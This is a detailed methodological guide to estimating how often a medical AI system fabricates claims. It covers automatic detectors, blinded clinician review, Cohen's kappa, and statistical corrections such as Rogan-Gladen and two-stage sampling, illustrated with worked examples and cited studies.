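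This makes detector benchmarks easy to misread, because most contain far more false answers than ordinary use does. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, which used real but mostly non-medical conversations, 31.4% of answers contained a hallucination. Qwen3-32B, which had the highest F1 of six open models, had a sensitivity of 65%, and 63% of the answers it flagged contained a hallucination. Those figures imply a specificity of about 83%. If fabrications occurred in 5% of answers and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, only about 17% of its flags would be correct.

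A team can usually miss fewer fabrications by accepting more false alarms, or the reverse. For example, lowering the entropy limit flags more answers, which raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. Since people will review the flags, a fairly low limit makes sense as long as they have time to read the flagged answers.

### Detectors that fail where the model fails

A detector's accuracy can also vary by topic, and it may be lowest on the topics where the system fabricates most.

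Sparse evidence affects the claim checker as well as the system it checks. If few documents discuss the dose of a rarely prescribed drug in children, the checker may find no support for a correct dose and flag it. Access to a search engine doesn't necessarily help. Min and colleagues found that the accuracy of Perplexity, which searches the web, fell by about half from the best-known to the most obscure people in their study. A detector that relies on similar searches could also be less accurate on obscure topics.

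If two professional bodies recommend different blood pressure targets, the verdict on a claim depends on which guideline the search returns. The cardiology audit described earlier found dozens of flags caused by differences between sources or editions. Searching only the map's reference standard reduces this problem if the team has decided which guideline takes priority.

Model judges can also make the same factual errors as the system, because developers train many models on similar text. If both models have learned that apixaban always needs a higher starting dose, the judge will not flag the sample answer. Using several judges may not help much. In the study of real conversations, none of the three majority-vote combinations had a higher F1 than Qwen3-32B alone. The researchers attribute this to the models making the same mistakes.

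Pandit and colleagues give some evidence that detection accuracy differs by subject. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, classified 67.7% of answers correctly on chemicals and drugs, 57.1% on diseases and 53.7% on psychiatry. The psychiatry figure comes from only about 67 questions, so the gap could be due to chance. If the gap is real, the raw flags would distort comparisons between psychiatry and other topics, and human checks would have to correct them.

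### What each method costs and needs

| Method | Work for each answer | What the team needs | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim checking | One split, then a search and a verdict for every claim | The stored question and answer, and a searchable reference standard | Claims that lose their context, and omissions |
| Citation checking | A database search for each citation and a verdict on each cited sentence | The stored answer, a bibliographic database and the papers' text | Claims without citations |
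| Semantic entropy | Ten or more new answers to each question, plus comparisons between them | The ability to rerun the same version of the system | Falsehoods that the system repeats |
| Model judge | One verdict, or one for each criterion | The stored question and answer, and a rubric if the judge uses one | Errors outside the rubric, and beliefs that it shares with the system |

None of these methods requires access to the model's internal numbers. One version of semantic entropy uses the probabilities the model assigns to its words, which many commercial systems don't reveal, but another only counts the answers in each group. A hospital with only a log of past answers can't use either version, because both require asking the system the questions again. If the vendor has updated the system since then, the new answers come from a different version of the system than the logged ones.

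Once clinicians have written a rubric, a model can grade answers with it cheaply. Farrow and colleagues spent $60 on model grading for LiveMedBench, one of their three benchmarks, or about two cents for each of roughly 3,300 answers. Min and colleagues, by contrast, paid people about $4 to check a single short biography.

Claim checking takes more resources because the work grows with the number of claims. When Farrow and colleagues tried MedScore's splitting method on their answers, it produced about 170 claims per answer, nearly five times as many as their simpler method. They lacked the resources to check them all, and the medical library that MedScore searches would have needed about 300 GB of memory.

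A team with a limited budget should look up every citation, since database searches cost little, and spend most of the rest on checking claims about doses, thresholds and named studies. It can skip general remarks that would not change a patient's treatment. Checking fewer claims in each answer also reduces the number of false alarms.

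## How should human reviewers check the answers?

Two clinicians from the right specialty should independently check each answer against the reference standard, without knowing whether a detector flagged the answer. A third should settle their disagreements. These precautions matter because clinicians, like detectors, miss errors and raise false alarms.

### Who reviews, and what they see

A cardiologist should check answers about heart disease, and a pharmacist could check answers about doses. Yang, Li and colleagues (*Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases*, 2025) gave 22 experienced gastroenterologists 67 difficult cases that began with digestive symptoms. The doctors' preferred diagnosis was right in 31.6% of responses when the cause was a digestive disease and in 20.0% when it lay in another specialty. The cases from other specialties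 don't seem to have been harder in themselves, because the study's seven language models did better on them (34.4%, against 20.9% on the digestive cases).

Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-guided agentic reasoning enables longitudinal synthesis of myeloma records at expert-level concordance*, give a good example of how to assign the work. They needed reference answers to 500 questions about 100 patients with myeloma, a blood cancer. Two of four oncologists answered each patient's questions, and the pairs were assigned at random so that none worked together much more often than the others. The oncologists could not see each other's answers or any model's output.

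For a hallucination map, the review screen should show:

- the question, with any earlier messages in the conversation
- the whole answer, with every checkable claim marked
- the current guideline, the drug label and a bibliographic database, all searchable

Reviewers should not see the detector's verdict, the system's name or the other reviewer's judgement. Software or an assistant should mark claims by the same rules in every answer, because marking only the suspicious ones would reveal the detector's verdict.

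Reviewers need to have the sources open while they check answers, because a fabricated claim can sound as plausible as a true one. Consulting outside sources also seems to help experts. The gastroenterologists' preferred diagnosis was right in 37.8% of answers when they consulted a colleague, a book or a search tool, and in 18.7% when they did not. They chose when to seek this help, so it may not account for the whole difference.

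### The order of judgements

The reviewer makes four judgements about each marked claim. The examples come from the previous section's apixaban answer, in which the model fabricated a higher starting dose for atrial fibrillation.

1. Is the claim checkable? "The dose is 10 mg twice a day for the first week" is. "Treatment should suit the patient" is not, and the reviewer moves on.
2. Does the reference standard support it? The reviewer searches the label, finds no such starting dose for atrial fibrillation, records the closest passage and labels the claim a fabrication.
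3. Does the claim address the question that the user asked? Here it does.
4. How severe is the likely harm? Doubling the dose of a blood thinner for a week could cause serious bleeding, so this claim gets the highest grade.

Reviewers grade harm last so that they check a dull claim as carefully as an alarming one. Moll and colleagues graded errors by their likely effect on the patient's management. When a second rater classified 46 of the system's apparent errors without seeing the original labels, kappa was 0.67 for six detailed categories and 0.80 for three broad ones. A map should therefore use only two or three grades of harm.

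Reviewers can't infer that an answer is harmful just because it contains a fabrication. Yang and colleagues found invented case details, such as symptoms the patient never had, in 685 of 1,876 model responses. For six of the seven models, responses with invented details were not significantly more likely to miss the diagnosis than those without them.

Reviewers should be able to choose "cannot be determined" for the second judgement only if a necessary source is unavailable, the sources conflict and the team has not decided which takes priority, or the claim is too ambiguous to check. Being unsure or short of time is not a sufficient reason. Neither is a completed search that found nothing, because that is the evidence for a fabrication.

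The oncologists in the myeloma study could similarly abstain. If one abstained, a senior haematologist checked the other's answer. The researchers excluded the 29 questions, out of 500, on which both abstained. Excluding answers from a map could hide its hardest questions, so the team should report how much the unsettled answers could change the rate. If reviewers find fabrications in six of 100 answers and cannot settle another four, the rate lies between 6% and 10%.

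### When the question causes the error

A cardiologist who types "anticoagulation in MS" probably means mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, but the system may answer about multiple sclerosis. If every claim in the answer is true of multiple sclerosis, the answer contains no fabrication, but it is useless to the cardiologist and possibly dangerous. Reviewers record this failure under the third judgement, separately from fabrication.

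Andrei, Giet and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and Hallucination Analysis of Large Language Models on European Anesthesiology Examinations*, tried to distinguish hallucination from confusion. They gave multiple-choice questions to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4 and asked each model to explain its reasoning. When a model got any option wrong, two examiners decided why. They called the response a hallucination if it contained false, invented or unsupported medical information even though the model seemed to understand the question. They called it confusion if the model misread ambiguous or complex wording but otherwise reasoned soundly.

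| Examination | Questions | Hallucination | Confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| French nurse anaesthetists | 100 | 11% to 16% | 8% to 14% |
| European diploma for doctors | 219 | 14.2% to 20.1% | 23.3% to 30.6% |

On the diploma questions, confusion was more common than hallucination in all four models. The hallucination rate averaged 17.2% across the models, but it would have been as high as 43.5% if the examiners had also counted confusion as hallucination.

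The definition of hallucination included ordinary factual errors, so these rates do not measure fabrication alone. The method may also have missed some fabrications, because a model could choose every option correctly and still invent a study in its explanation. The boundary between the two categories is also uncertain. The examiners judged every response together, so the study did not measure how often they would have disagreed, a limitation the researchers acknowledge.

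### Why the flag stays hidden

Reviewers should receive flagged and unflagged answers mixed in random order, with the flags hidden. If they saw only flagged answers, they would expect a fabrication in each and might mark a sound answer as fabricated. If they could see the flags, they might simply agree with them.

Reviewers would often be mistaken to agree with an automatic flag, because many flags are wrong. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, two automatic verifiers agreed only moderately (kappa 0.505), and an expert check found that about 5% of the claims the system accepted were not clinically correct. Reviewers who saw only flagged claims would miss those errors.

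Experiments on diagnosis show that wrong AI suggestions can strongly sway even experienced clinicians. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes one in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the supposed AI rating was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

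Training in AI does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a model's output. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's advice on six cases. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three cases. That group's diagnostic scores averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the group with unaltered advice. The scores cover all six cases, so the effect on the three with wrong advice was probably larger.

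An explanation beside the flag would not reliably help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce deference and can increase trust in wrong advice. It also reports that people defer more when advice is harder to check, which is another reason to make the sources easy to access.

Those studies tested diagnosis, whereas Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, studied labelling, which is closer to a reviewer's task. They asked 410 online workers to label quotations from community discussions by theme. The workers who also saw labels suggested by a language model were no faster than the others, but they generally felt more confident and chose labels closer to the model's. When the researchers graded the model against those workers' labels, its measured performance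 rose.

The same circularity would affect a hallucination map. If reviewers could see a detector's flags, the detector would seem more accurate than it is, and any correction based on its apparent accuracy would be wrong. The effect may be smaller for clinicians checking a dose against a label, since that leaves much less room for interpretation than identifying themes in the discussions.

Flags may still help in ordinary care. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tested this with 72 physicians, who could consult ChatGPT-5.1's advice on six cases. The advice contained errors in three of them. Some physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the average assessment of three other models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the advice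 alone.

Flags might also help clinicians find omissions. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, analysed 75 clinician reviews of machine-written medical summaries. Clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions without flags and 60.3% with them, and took no longer with flags. The researchers describe this study as preliminary.

A hospital could reasonably show flags to the doctors who use its system while hiding them from the people measuring its fabrication rate. Reviewers can also record a final verdict, then see the flag and add a second verdict if they change their minds. The team should use the first verdict for the map and the second to find answers that need repair. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* similarly recommends that clinicians make an independent assessment first.

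### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of answers on which two reviewers give the same verdict. It can be high by chance. If both reviewers call 95% of answers sound, they will agree on most answers even if they choose at random which ones to call fabricated. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The table shows two hypothetical sets of 100 answers. The reviewers disagree on six answers in each set.

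| | Fabrications common | Fabrications rare |
|---|---|---|
| Both say fabricated | 37 | 2 |
| Only reviewer A says fabricated | 3 | 3 |
| Only reviewer B says fabricated | 3 | 3 |
| Both say sound | 57 | 92 |
| Observed agreement | 94% | 94% |
| Chance agreement | 52% | 90.5% |
| Kappa | 0.88 | 0.37 |

In the right-hand column, each reviewer calls 5 answers fabricated and 95 sound. By chance, both would call 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of answers fabricated and 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% sound, so they would agree on 90.5%. Kappa is therefore (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or 0.37.

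A low kappa of this kind points to a real weakness, though researchers sometimes dismiss it as a statistical quirk. Of the eight answers that at least one reviewer called fabricated, both reviewers called only two fabricated. They usually agree that an answer is sound but often disagree about which answers are fabricated, and the map depends on identifying the fabricated ones. A team should publish all four counts as well as kappa so that readers can see this pattern.

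In the textbook study by Colelough and colleagues, two annotators disagreed about the validity of only 15 of 410 short-answer items. Yet Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa that works for any number of raters, was −0.019. The formula gives that value if the annotators never agreed that an item was invalid. The study's headline agreement of 0.92 is from a different version, weighted kappa, and does not reveal this problem.

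### Agreement in clinical studies

The studies by Yang, Moll and Colelough and their colleagues show how much agreement depends on the task.

| Study | What the reviewers judged | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Whether a response invents details of the case | 95.7% | 0.906 |
| Moll and colleagues | A fact found in one record | 83.3% | 0.69 |
| Moll and colleagues | Events across several records or dates | 74.6% | 0.60 |
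| Moll and colleagues | Whether a patient meets a set of criteria | 61.4% | 0.57 |
| Colelough and colleagues | Validity of short-answer items | 96.3% | −0.019 |

Yang and colleagues had two pairs of physicians independently check every response against the case record. They disagreed on 81 of the 1,876 responses, giving a kappa of 0.906, and two more physicians settled those cases. High agreement was easier to reach because the reviewers were checking whether a symptom appeared in a short case record. The kappa was also high because hallucinations were common, appearing in 36.5% of responses. If they had appeared in only 5%, the same raw agreement would have given a kappa of about 0.55. A team mapping a system that rarely fabricates is therefore unlikely to match the kappa in this study.

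A low kappa can reflect real disagreement as well as rare answers. When two oncologists answered simple questions about a second set of patients, from an American critical care database, they agreed on 75% and kappa was 0.34. Moll and colleagues attribute the low value to 72.5% of the answers being "False". But even if the two answers had been equally common, 75% agreement would have given a kappa of only 0.50, so the oncologists' disagreements account for much of the gap between 0.34 and a perfect kappa of 1.

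### Settling disagreements

The adjudicator should see both verdicts and the evidence each reviewer cited, but not the detector's flag. The adjudicator must be free to reject both verdicts. In the myeloma study, a senior haematologist followed this procedure and recorded why the oncologists had disagreed.

Most of the disagreements were minor. Of the 143 questions that the haematologist settled, 39.2% had answers that meant the same thing, 36.4% had differences too small to affect care, and only 8.4% involved a clinically significant disagreement. A team that records why its reviewers disagree can prevent many disagreements by clarifying its instructions, for example by telling reviewers to treat brand and generic drug names as equivalent.

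Adjudicated answers can still be wrong. Moll and colleagues' AI system differed from the reference answers on 115 questions, and the haematologist reviewed each case again. The reference answer was wrong in 11 of them, and both answers were defensible in 39 others. Without this review, the system's apparent error rate would have been about twice the 12.2% that the study reports. The same haematologist had also drafted the questions and settled the disagreements, and was not formally blinded to the system's performance, so the severity labels could be biased. A hospital should give these jobs to different people and have someone recheck the source for every confirmed fabrication before publishing the map.

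Some disagreements have no single right answer because professional bodies recommend different treatments. If a recognised guideline supports a claim, the claim is not a fabrication, even if the reviewer prefers another guideline. The team should label such a claim "contested" and count it separately.

The map should also show reviewer agreement for each topic. Suppose psychiatrists mark 8% of psychiatry answers as fabricated and cardiologists mark 4% of cardiology answers. The system may fabricate more about psychiatry, or the psychiatrists may be stricter. To help separate these explanations, both groups can check the same small set of answers for things that take no specialist knowledge to judge, such as whether a cited paper exists.

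### Calibration, time and fatigue

Before the review begins, every reviewer should judge the same 50 or so practice answers, including some with known fabrications. They should then compare verdicts, rewrite any rule that led to disagreement, and repeat the exercise with new answers until agreement stops improving. The practice answers should not count towards the hallucination rates, because the reviewers have discussed them.

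Published costs are a low starting point for a budget. Colelough and colleagues' annotators took an average of 2.05 minutes per judgement. At $20 an hour, they put the cost at $0.68 per item for checking one answer against its paragraph and $2.65 per item for ranking and rating answers from eight models. They also cite a cost of about $9 per item for RealMedQA, a set of clinical questions and answers that went through three rounds of expert review.

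Hospital reviewers will usually take longer, because they have to find the evidence as well as read it. Yang and colleagues estimated that a gastroenterologist diagnosing a case spent about 3.9 minutes without help, 8.7 minutes with one source of help and 11.8 minutes with two, which suggests how much time a search can add.

If each review takes ten minutes, having two clinicians each check the same 1,000 answers would take 333 hours in total. At $120 an hour, this would cost $40,000, or $40 per answer, before any adjudication. An assistant can reduce this cost by checking whether cited papers exist, leaving the clinicians to judge whether the papers support the answers and whether the answers could cause harm.

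The team can also give only some answers a second review, as Colelough and colleagues did. It should choose those answers at random. If the second reviewer checked only answers marked "fabricated", they would correct false alarms but not the fabrications the first reviewer missed, so the measured rate would be too low.

To estimate how many fabrications reviewers miss, the team can plant some by changing a dose in a correct answer or adding a trial that does not exist. Reviewers should know that the set contains planted errors but not where they are. If they catch 34 of 40, their estimated sensitivity is 85%, with a 95% interval from 71% to 93%. The team then removes the planted answers from the results.

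Planted errors can also reveal fatigue. If reviewers catch fewer of them late in a session, the sessions are too long. Each reviewer should get the answers in a different random order. If everyone worked through cardiology first and psychiatry last, tired reviewers could miss more fabrications in psychiatry, making the model look safer on that topic than it is.

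## How do human checks correct the measured rates?

Reviewers have to check a random sample of the answers the detector did not flag, as well as the flagged ones. If they check only flagged answers, the measured rate leaves out every fabrication the detector missed. A topic where the detector misses many fabrications can then look safer than one where it misses few.

### Why checking only flagged answers misleads

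Suppose a system gives 10,000 answers and 500 contain a fabrication, so the true rate is 5%. The detector flags 70% of the fabricated answers (its sensitivity) and leaves 92% of the others unflagged (its specificity).

| | Flagged | Unflagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 350 | 150 | 500 |
| Sound | 760 | 8,740 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,110 | 8,890 | 10,000 |

Counting every flag as a fabrication gives a rate of 11.1%, more than double the true rate. If reviewers check all 1,110 flagged answers and confirm 350 fabrications, the rate drops to 3.5%, which is too low. Checking the flags more carefully can't raise it, because the other 150 fabrications are in unflagged answers that nobody has read.

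Suppose reviewers also check 300 of the 8,890 unflagged answers, chosen at random. They should find about five fabrications. Five in 300 is a rate of 1.67%, which implies about 148 fabrications among all 8,890 unflagged answers. Adding the 350 confirmed flags gives an estimated 498 fabricated answers, an overall rate of 5.0%.

The Wilson interval for five in 300 runs from 0.7% to 3.8%, so the detector could have missed about 60 to 340 fabrications. The 95% interval for the overall rate is therefore 4.1% to 6.9%. All of that uncertainty comes from sampling the unflagged answers, because reviewers have read every flagged one. Each fabrication found in the sample of 300 represents about 30 among all the unflagged answers, so finding six instead of five would raise the overall rate by 0.3 percentage points.

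The 10,000 answers are also a sample of what the system will say in future, which adds some uncertainty. The check of 300 answers still accounts for about 90% of the variance (the square of the standard error).

### How uneven detection reverses a map

A detector may catch fabrications more reliably in one topic than in another. In the next example, each topic has 1,000 answers, and reviewers have already removed the false alarms.

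| | Topic A | Topic B |
|---|---|---|
| True fabrication rate | 4% | 6% |
| Detector's sensitivity | 90% | 50% |
| Fabricated answers flagged | 36 | 30 |
| Fabricated answers missed | 4 | 30 |
| Rate from confirmed flags | 3.6% | 3.0% |

The model fabricates more often in topic B, but the map shows a higher rate in A, so a developer might work on the wrong topic. Checking a random sample of unflagged answers would reveal the error. If specificity is 92% in both topics, 300 unflagged answers from each would contain one or two fabrications in A and about ten in B.

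Some detectors miss certain kinds of error far more than others. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, compared an automatic judge with full human review of conversations with their company's food-ordering agent. They rated the judge as moderately good at catching errors visible in a single message, such as an invented statistic. It caught almost none that depended on the whole conversation, such as losing track of which order the customer was confirming. For the same reason, a judge could have low sensitivity on a clinical topic with many follow-up questions.

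### The Rogan-Gladen correction

A team that knows the detector's sensitivity and specificity can correct the flag rate by calculation. Epidemiologists use this method, the Rogan-Gladen correction, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it from the two ways of testing positive. For a detector with sensitivity *s* and specificity *c*, and a true fabrication rate *r*, the flag rate *f* is:

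f = s × r + (1 − c) × (1 − r)

The first part is the fabrications that the detector catches, and the second is its false alarms. Solving for *r* gives:

r = (f + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

In the first example, the corrected rate is (0.111 + 0.92 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.92 − 1) = 0.031 / 0.62 = 5%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) both apply the formula to model judges. They estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set of answers with both human and machine labels.

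When fabrications are rare, a small error in the estimated specificity has a large effect on the corrected rate. With the same flag rate of 11.1%, a specificity of 93% would give a corrected rate of 6.5%, and a specificity of 91% would give 3.4%.

An estimate of specificity can easily be off by that much. Suppose the calibration set is another 500 random answers, 25 of them fabricated. Under Edwards and colleagues' variance formula, the corrected rate would have a margin of about ±4.1 points. Reporting the share of fabrications among those 500 answers, without using the detector, would give a margin of ±1.9 points. The correction is therefore a poor choice when the team already has a random sample with human labels. It makes more sense when the calibration set is large, or when the set was deliberately built with a high share of fabrications and so can't give the rate directly.

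The same problem affects a medical example from Edwards and colleagues. A rapid HIV test was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant people, or 5.3%, and the correction reduced this to 2.4%. The corrected figure had a standard error of 3.7 points, mainly because specificity was estimated from only 32 uninfected people, one of whom had tested positive. If two had tested positive, the corrected prevalence would have been negative.

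The correction fails or becomes unreliable in several situations:

- **The detector does no better than chance.** If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the formula divides by zero. If they add up to only slightly more than 1, small errors in the inputs become large errors in the result.
- **The flag rate is lower than the false alarm rate.** The corrected rate is then negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handled such cases by setting the rate to zero. On a map, "not estimable" would be better, because a reader could mistake zero for evidence of safety.
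- **Too few labels support the specificity estimate.** *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three for a film catalogue, and three of the catalogue's four corrected rates fell below zero.
- **The detector flags nothing.** In one batch of 100 conversations, the system that Zhang and colleagues studied reported no failures, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The researchers traced this to a design fault. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge noted suspected problems in 125, but the final pass-or-fail check never used those notes.
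- **Sensitivity or specificity differs between the calibration set and the new answers.** A calibration set of cardiology answers may be a poor guide to psychiatry.

When sensitivity differs between topics, correcting with an average can still rank them in the wrong order. Once reviewers have removed the false alarms, the formula reduces to dividing the confirmed rate by the sensitivity. For the two topics above, this gives 3.6% / 0.9 = 4% for A and 3.0% / 0.5 = 6% for B, which are the true rates. Using the average sensitivity of 70% for both would give 5.1% for A and 4.3% for B, so A would still look worse.

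Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme case in real data. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 on a set of biology questions, but a model judge's raw ratings put it 12.7 points behind. Applying the Rogan-Gladen correction with the same sensitivity and specificity for both models widened that gap to 33.0 points. Using separate values for each model removed most of the bias, but the 95% interval ran from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 points ahead. Fiedler compared models, but the same arithmetic applies to comparing topics.

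The usual interval for the corrected rate is also unreliable. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that Rogan and Gladen's original interval performs poorly because it relies on a normal approximation. Resampling both the new answers and the calibration set many times can instead show how much the corrected rate varies.

### The two-stage estimator

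The two-stage estimator uses human checks of the same answers that the machine rated, so it doesn't need separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Jane Paik Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, describes the design. In the first stage, a model rates every answer. In the second, people rate a random part of them. The estimated rate is:

(sum of *m* over all answers + sum of (*h* − *m*) / π over reviewed answers) / N

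Here *m* is the machine rating (1 for a flag and 0 otherwise), *h* is the human verdict (1 for a fabrication and 0 otherwise), π is the answer's probability of selection for review, and N is the total number of answers. Dividing by π lets each reviewed answer also represent similar unreviewed answers.

For the 10,000 answers in the first example, the calculation has four steps:

1. Add the machine ratings, which gives 1,110.
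2. Subtract the 760 false alarms. Reviewers read every flagged answer, so π is 1 and each false alarm counts once.
3. Add the missed fabrications. For unflagged answers, π is 300 / 8,890, so each of the five fabrications counts 29.6 times, for a total of 148.
4. Divide 1,110 − 760 + 148 by 10,000, which gives 5.0%.

The estimate is right on average even if the detector is poor, because the weighted human corrections cancel the detector's errors over repeated samples. A poor detector only makes the interval wider. But the team must know each answer's probability of being selected for human checking, and none can be zero. If people check only flagged answers, the unflagged ones have a probability of zero, and weighting cannot correct the detector's errors among them.

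Kim contrasts this design with a common practice in which experts rate a convenient set of answers, researchers report that the model agrees with the experts, and the model then does all the rating. In that practice, the experts' ratings are used only to justify using the model, not to correct the final result.

To map the rates, the team should apply the estimator to each topic separately. The many fabrications missed in topic B then raise only topic B's rate, and the reversal in the second example disappears if the samples are large enough.

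If the detector gives a probability of fabrication, the team should use it as *m* instead of a yes-or-no flag. Wang and Li (*Beyond Hard Labels*, 2026) compared the two using three models and three collections of social science texts. After human correction, probabilities gave smaller errors in all nine comparisons, by 3.4% to 20.8% when they used the model's output directly. Without human correction, probabilities did better in only five. The study estimated differences between groups of texts rather than fabrication rates, so the gains for a map could be larger or smaller.

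### How many human reviews does a team need?

The answer depends on how well the machine ratings predict the human ones. Kim measures this with R², the squared correlation between the two, which is 0 if the machine ratings are useless and 1 if they predict the human ratings perfectly. If people review a share π of the N answers at random, the design is as precise as a fully human review of *n\** answers, where:

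1 / n\* = (1 / N) × [1 + (1 − R²) × (1 − π) / π]

In Kim's example, the target is the precision that 200 human reviews alone would give, and R² is 0.70. With 2,000 machine ratings, 65 human reviews are enough. With only 400 machine ratings, 100 human reviews meet the target, though about 93 would be enough by the formula. Meeting the target takes at least 60 human reviews (200 × (1 − 0.70)), however many answers the machine rates.

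An R² of 0.70 is optimistic for rare fabrications. The next table applies Kim's formula to the detector with 70% sensitivity and 92% specificity, with the same target of 200 and with 2,000 machine ratings.

| True fabrication rate | R² | Human reviews needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.41 | About 122 |
| 5% | 0.19 | About 166 |
| 1% | 0.05 | About 191 |

When fabrications are rare, most flags are false alarms, so the detector saves reviewers almost no work at a fabrication rate of 1%. If the team had 2,000 machine-rated answers on a topic and chose answers to review at random, regardless of their flags, it would need about 388 human reviews to measure a 5% rate to within two percentage points, compared with 456 without the detector.

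### Which answers should people review?

A team can save more work by reviewing a different share of each group. Kim gives an example with two groups of 500 answers, again aiming for the precision of 200 human reviews. The machine predicts human judgments well in one group (R² = 0.8) and less well in the other (R² = 0.3). The design with the fewest reviews has 33 in the first group and 61 in the second, for a total of 94. Another design that meets the target needs 195 reviews because it puts 150 of them in the first group, where the machine does well.

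The comparison between 94 and 195 overstates the value of uneven sampling, because few teams would choose a split that requires 195 reviews. By Kim's formula, reviewing the same share of both groups would take about 101 reviews, only seven more than the best design. The largest saving Kim reports over equal shares is 12.9%.

Dividing answers by whether the detector flagged them can make a bigger difference, because fabrications are much more common among flagged answers. The table compares the design from the first example, which used 1,410 reviews, with two others that use the same number of reviews. It treats the 10,000 answers as the whole population.

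| Design | Flagged answers reviewed | Unflagged answers reviewed | Margin for the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All flagged answers and 300 others | 1,110 | 300 | ±1.3 points |
| Random sample that ignores flags | About 157 | About 1,253 | ±1.1 points |
| Neyman allocation | 438 | 972 | ±0.8 points |

Reading every flagged answer is the worst of these designs for estimating the rate, because it uses most of the reviews on 11% of the answers and leaves too few for the rest. It still makes sense if the team also wants to find as many fabrications as possible and fix their causes. A team that only needs the rate should review a random sample of the flagged answers and use the time saved to check more unflagged ones.

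Mozer and colleagues show that sampling separately within groups helps most when the machine's average error differs between groups, for instance when the detector raises false alarms about one topic and misses fabrications in another. In their simulations, sampling by group did almost no harm when the errors had no such pattern, so dividing the sample by topic as well as by flag carries little risk if each group gets enough reviews.

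In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) separated the benefit of choosing a better sample from the benefit of correcting the estimate afterwards. They used three sets of human preferences between answers, and human judgements of whether cited evidence supported the answers of 19 question-answering systems. They sorted answers into ten bins by automatic score, reviewed the same share of each bin, and weighted the human results by bin size. On the preference data, sampling without the bins made the mean squared error 7% to 62% higher. With the bins, even the best possible linear correction reduced the error by only 1.00% to 5.27% across all the data.

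The worked example shows why the two benefits overlap. If the groups are "flagged" and "unflagged", every answer in a group has the same machine rating. The ratings then cancel out of the two-stage formula, so weighting the human results for each group also gives 498 fabrications.

Liu and colleagues also tested uneven sampling, using the automatic scores to predict where human verdicts would vary. Across the 19 systems, the change in error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the method cut human reviews of the highest-scoring answers from 25 to five because those answers seemed almost certain to be good, but people judged only 77% of them supported.

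A team should therefore base uneven sampling on earlier human reviews rather than on the detector's confidence. If it has no such reviews, it is safer to sample the same share of each score bin within a topic.

### When the correction is unreliable

A small pilot study can overstate how well the machine predicts human verdicts. Suppose a team plans for an R² of 0.70 and collects 65 human reviews and 2,000 machine ratings, but the true R² is 0.40. By Kim's formula, the estimated rate would be only as precise as one from 106 human reviews alone, instead of the intended 200. It would still be right on average, but its interval would be wider than planned. Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low R². If the team had assumed 0.40, it would have planned 125 human reviews.

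Using a pilot to decide where to review next can also increase the error. For all 19 systems, Liu and colleagues found a higher error with this method than when they allocated reviews by automatic scores alone. Averaging the two allocations reduced the error for 17 systems, but the usual 95% intervals then contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

Rare fabrications cause a different problem when the team divides its reviews among topics. Suppose the first example covers ten topics of equal size, and reviewers check 30 unflagged answers in each. In a topic with the average share of missed fabrications, they have about a 60% chance of finding none, which would leave the topic's estimated rate at 3.5%. Finding one would raise the estimate to about 6.5%. Two topics with the same true rate could easily get these different estimates, so the corrected overall rate would be useful, but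 the team couldn't rely on differences between topics. To compare topics, the team needs to check more unflagged answers in each or merge some topics.

Agreement between people and models can also vary by subject. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and models (weighted kappa) ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of the replies. In Fiedler's study, one judge's sensitivity and specificity for Gemma's answers added up to 1.40 in mathematics but only 1.09 in biology, barely above the 1.00 expected by chance.

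A good overall result can hide such differences. The judge in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* made 24 errors, eight in one direction and 16 in the other. These partly cancelled, so its overall rate was off by four points, but its rate for one catalogue was off by 7.5. A team should therefore report missed fabrications and false alarms separately for each topic.

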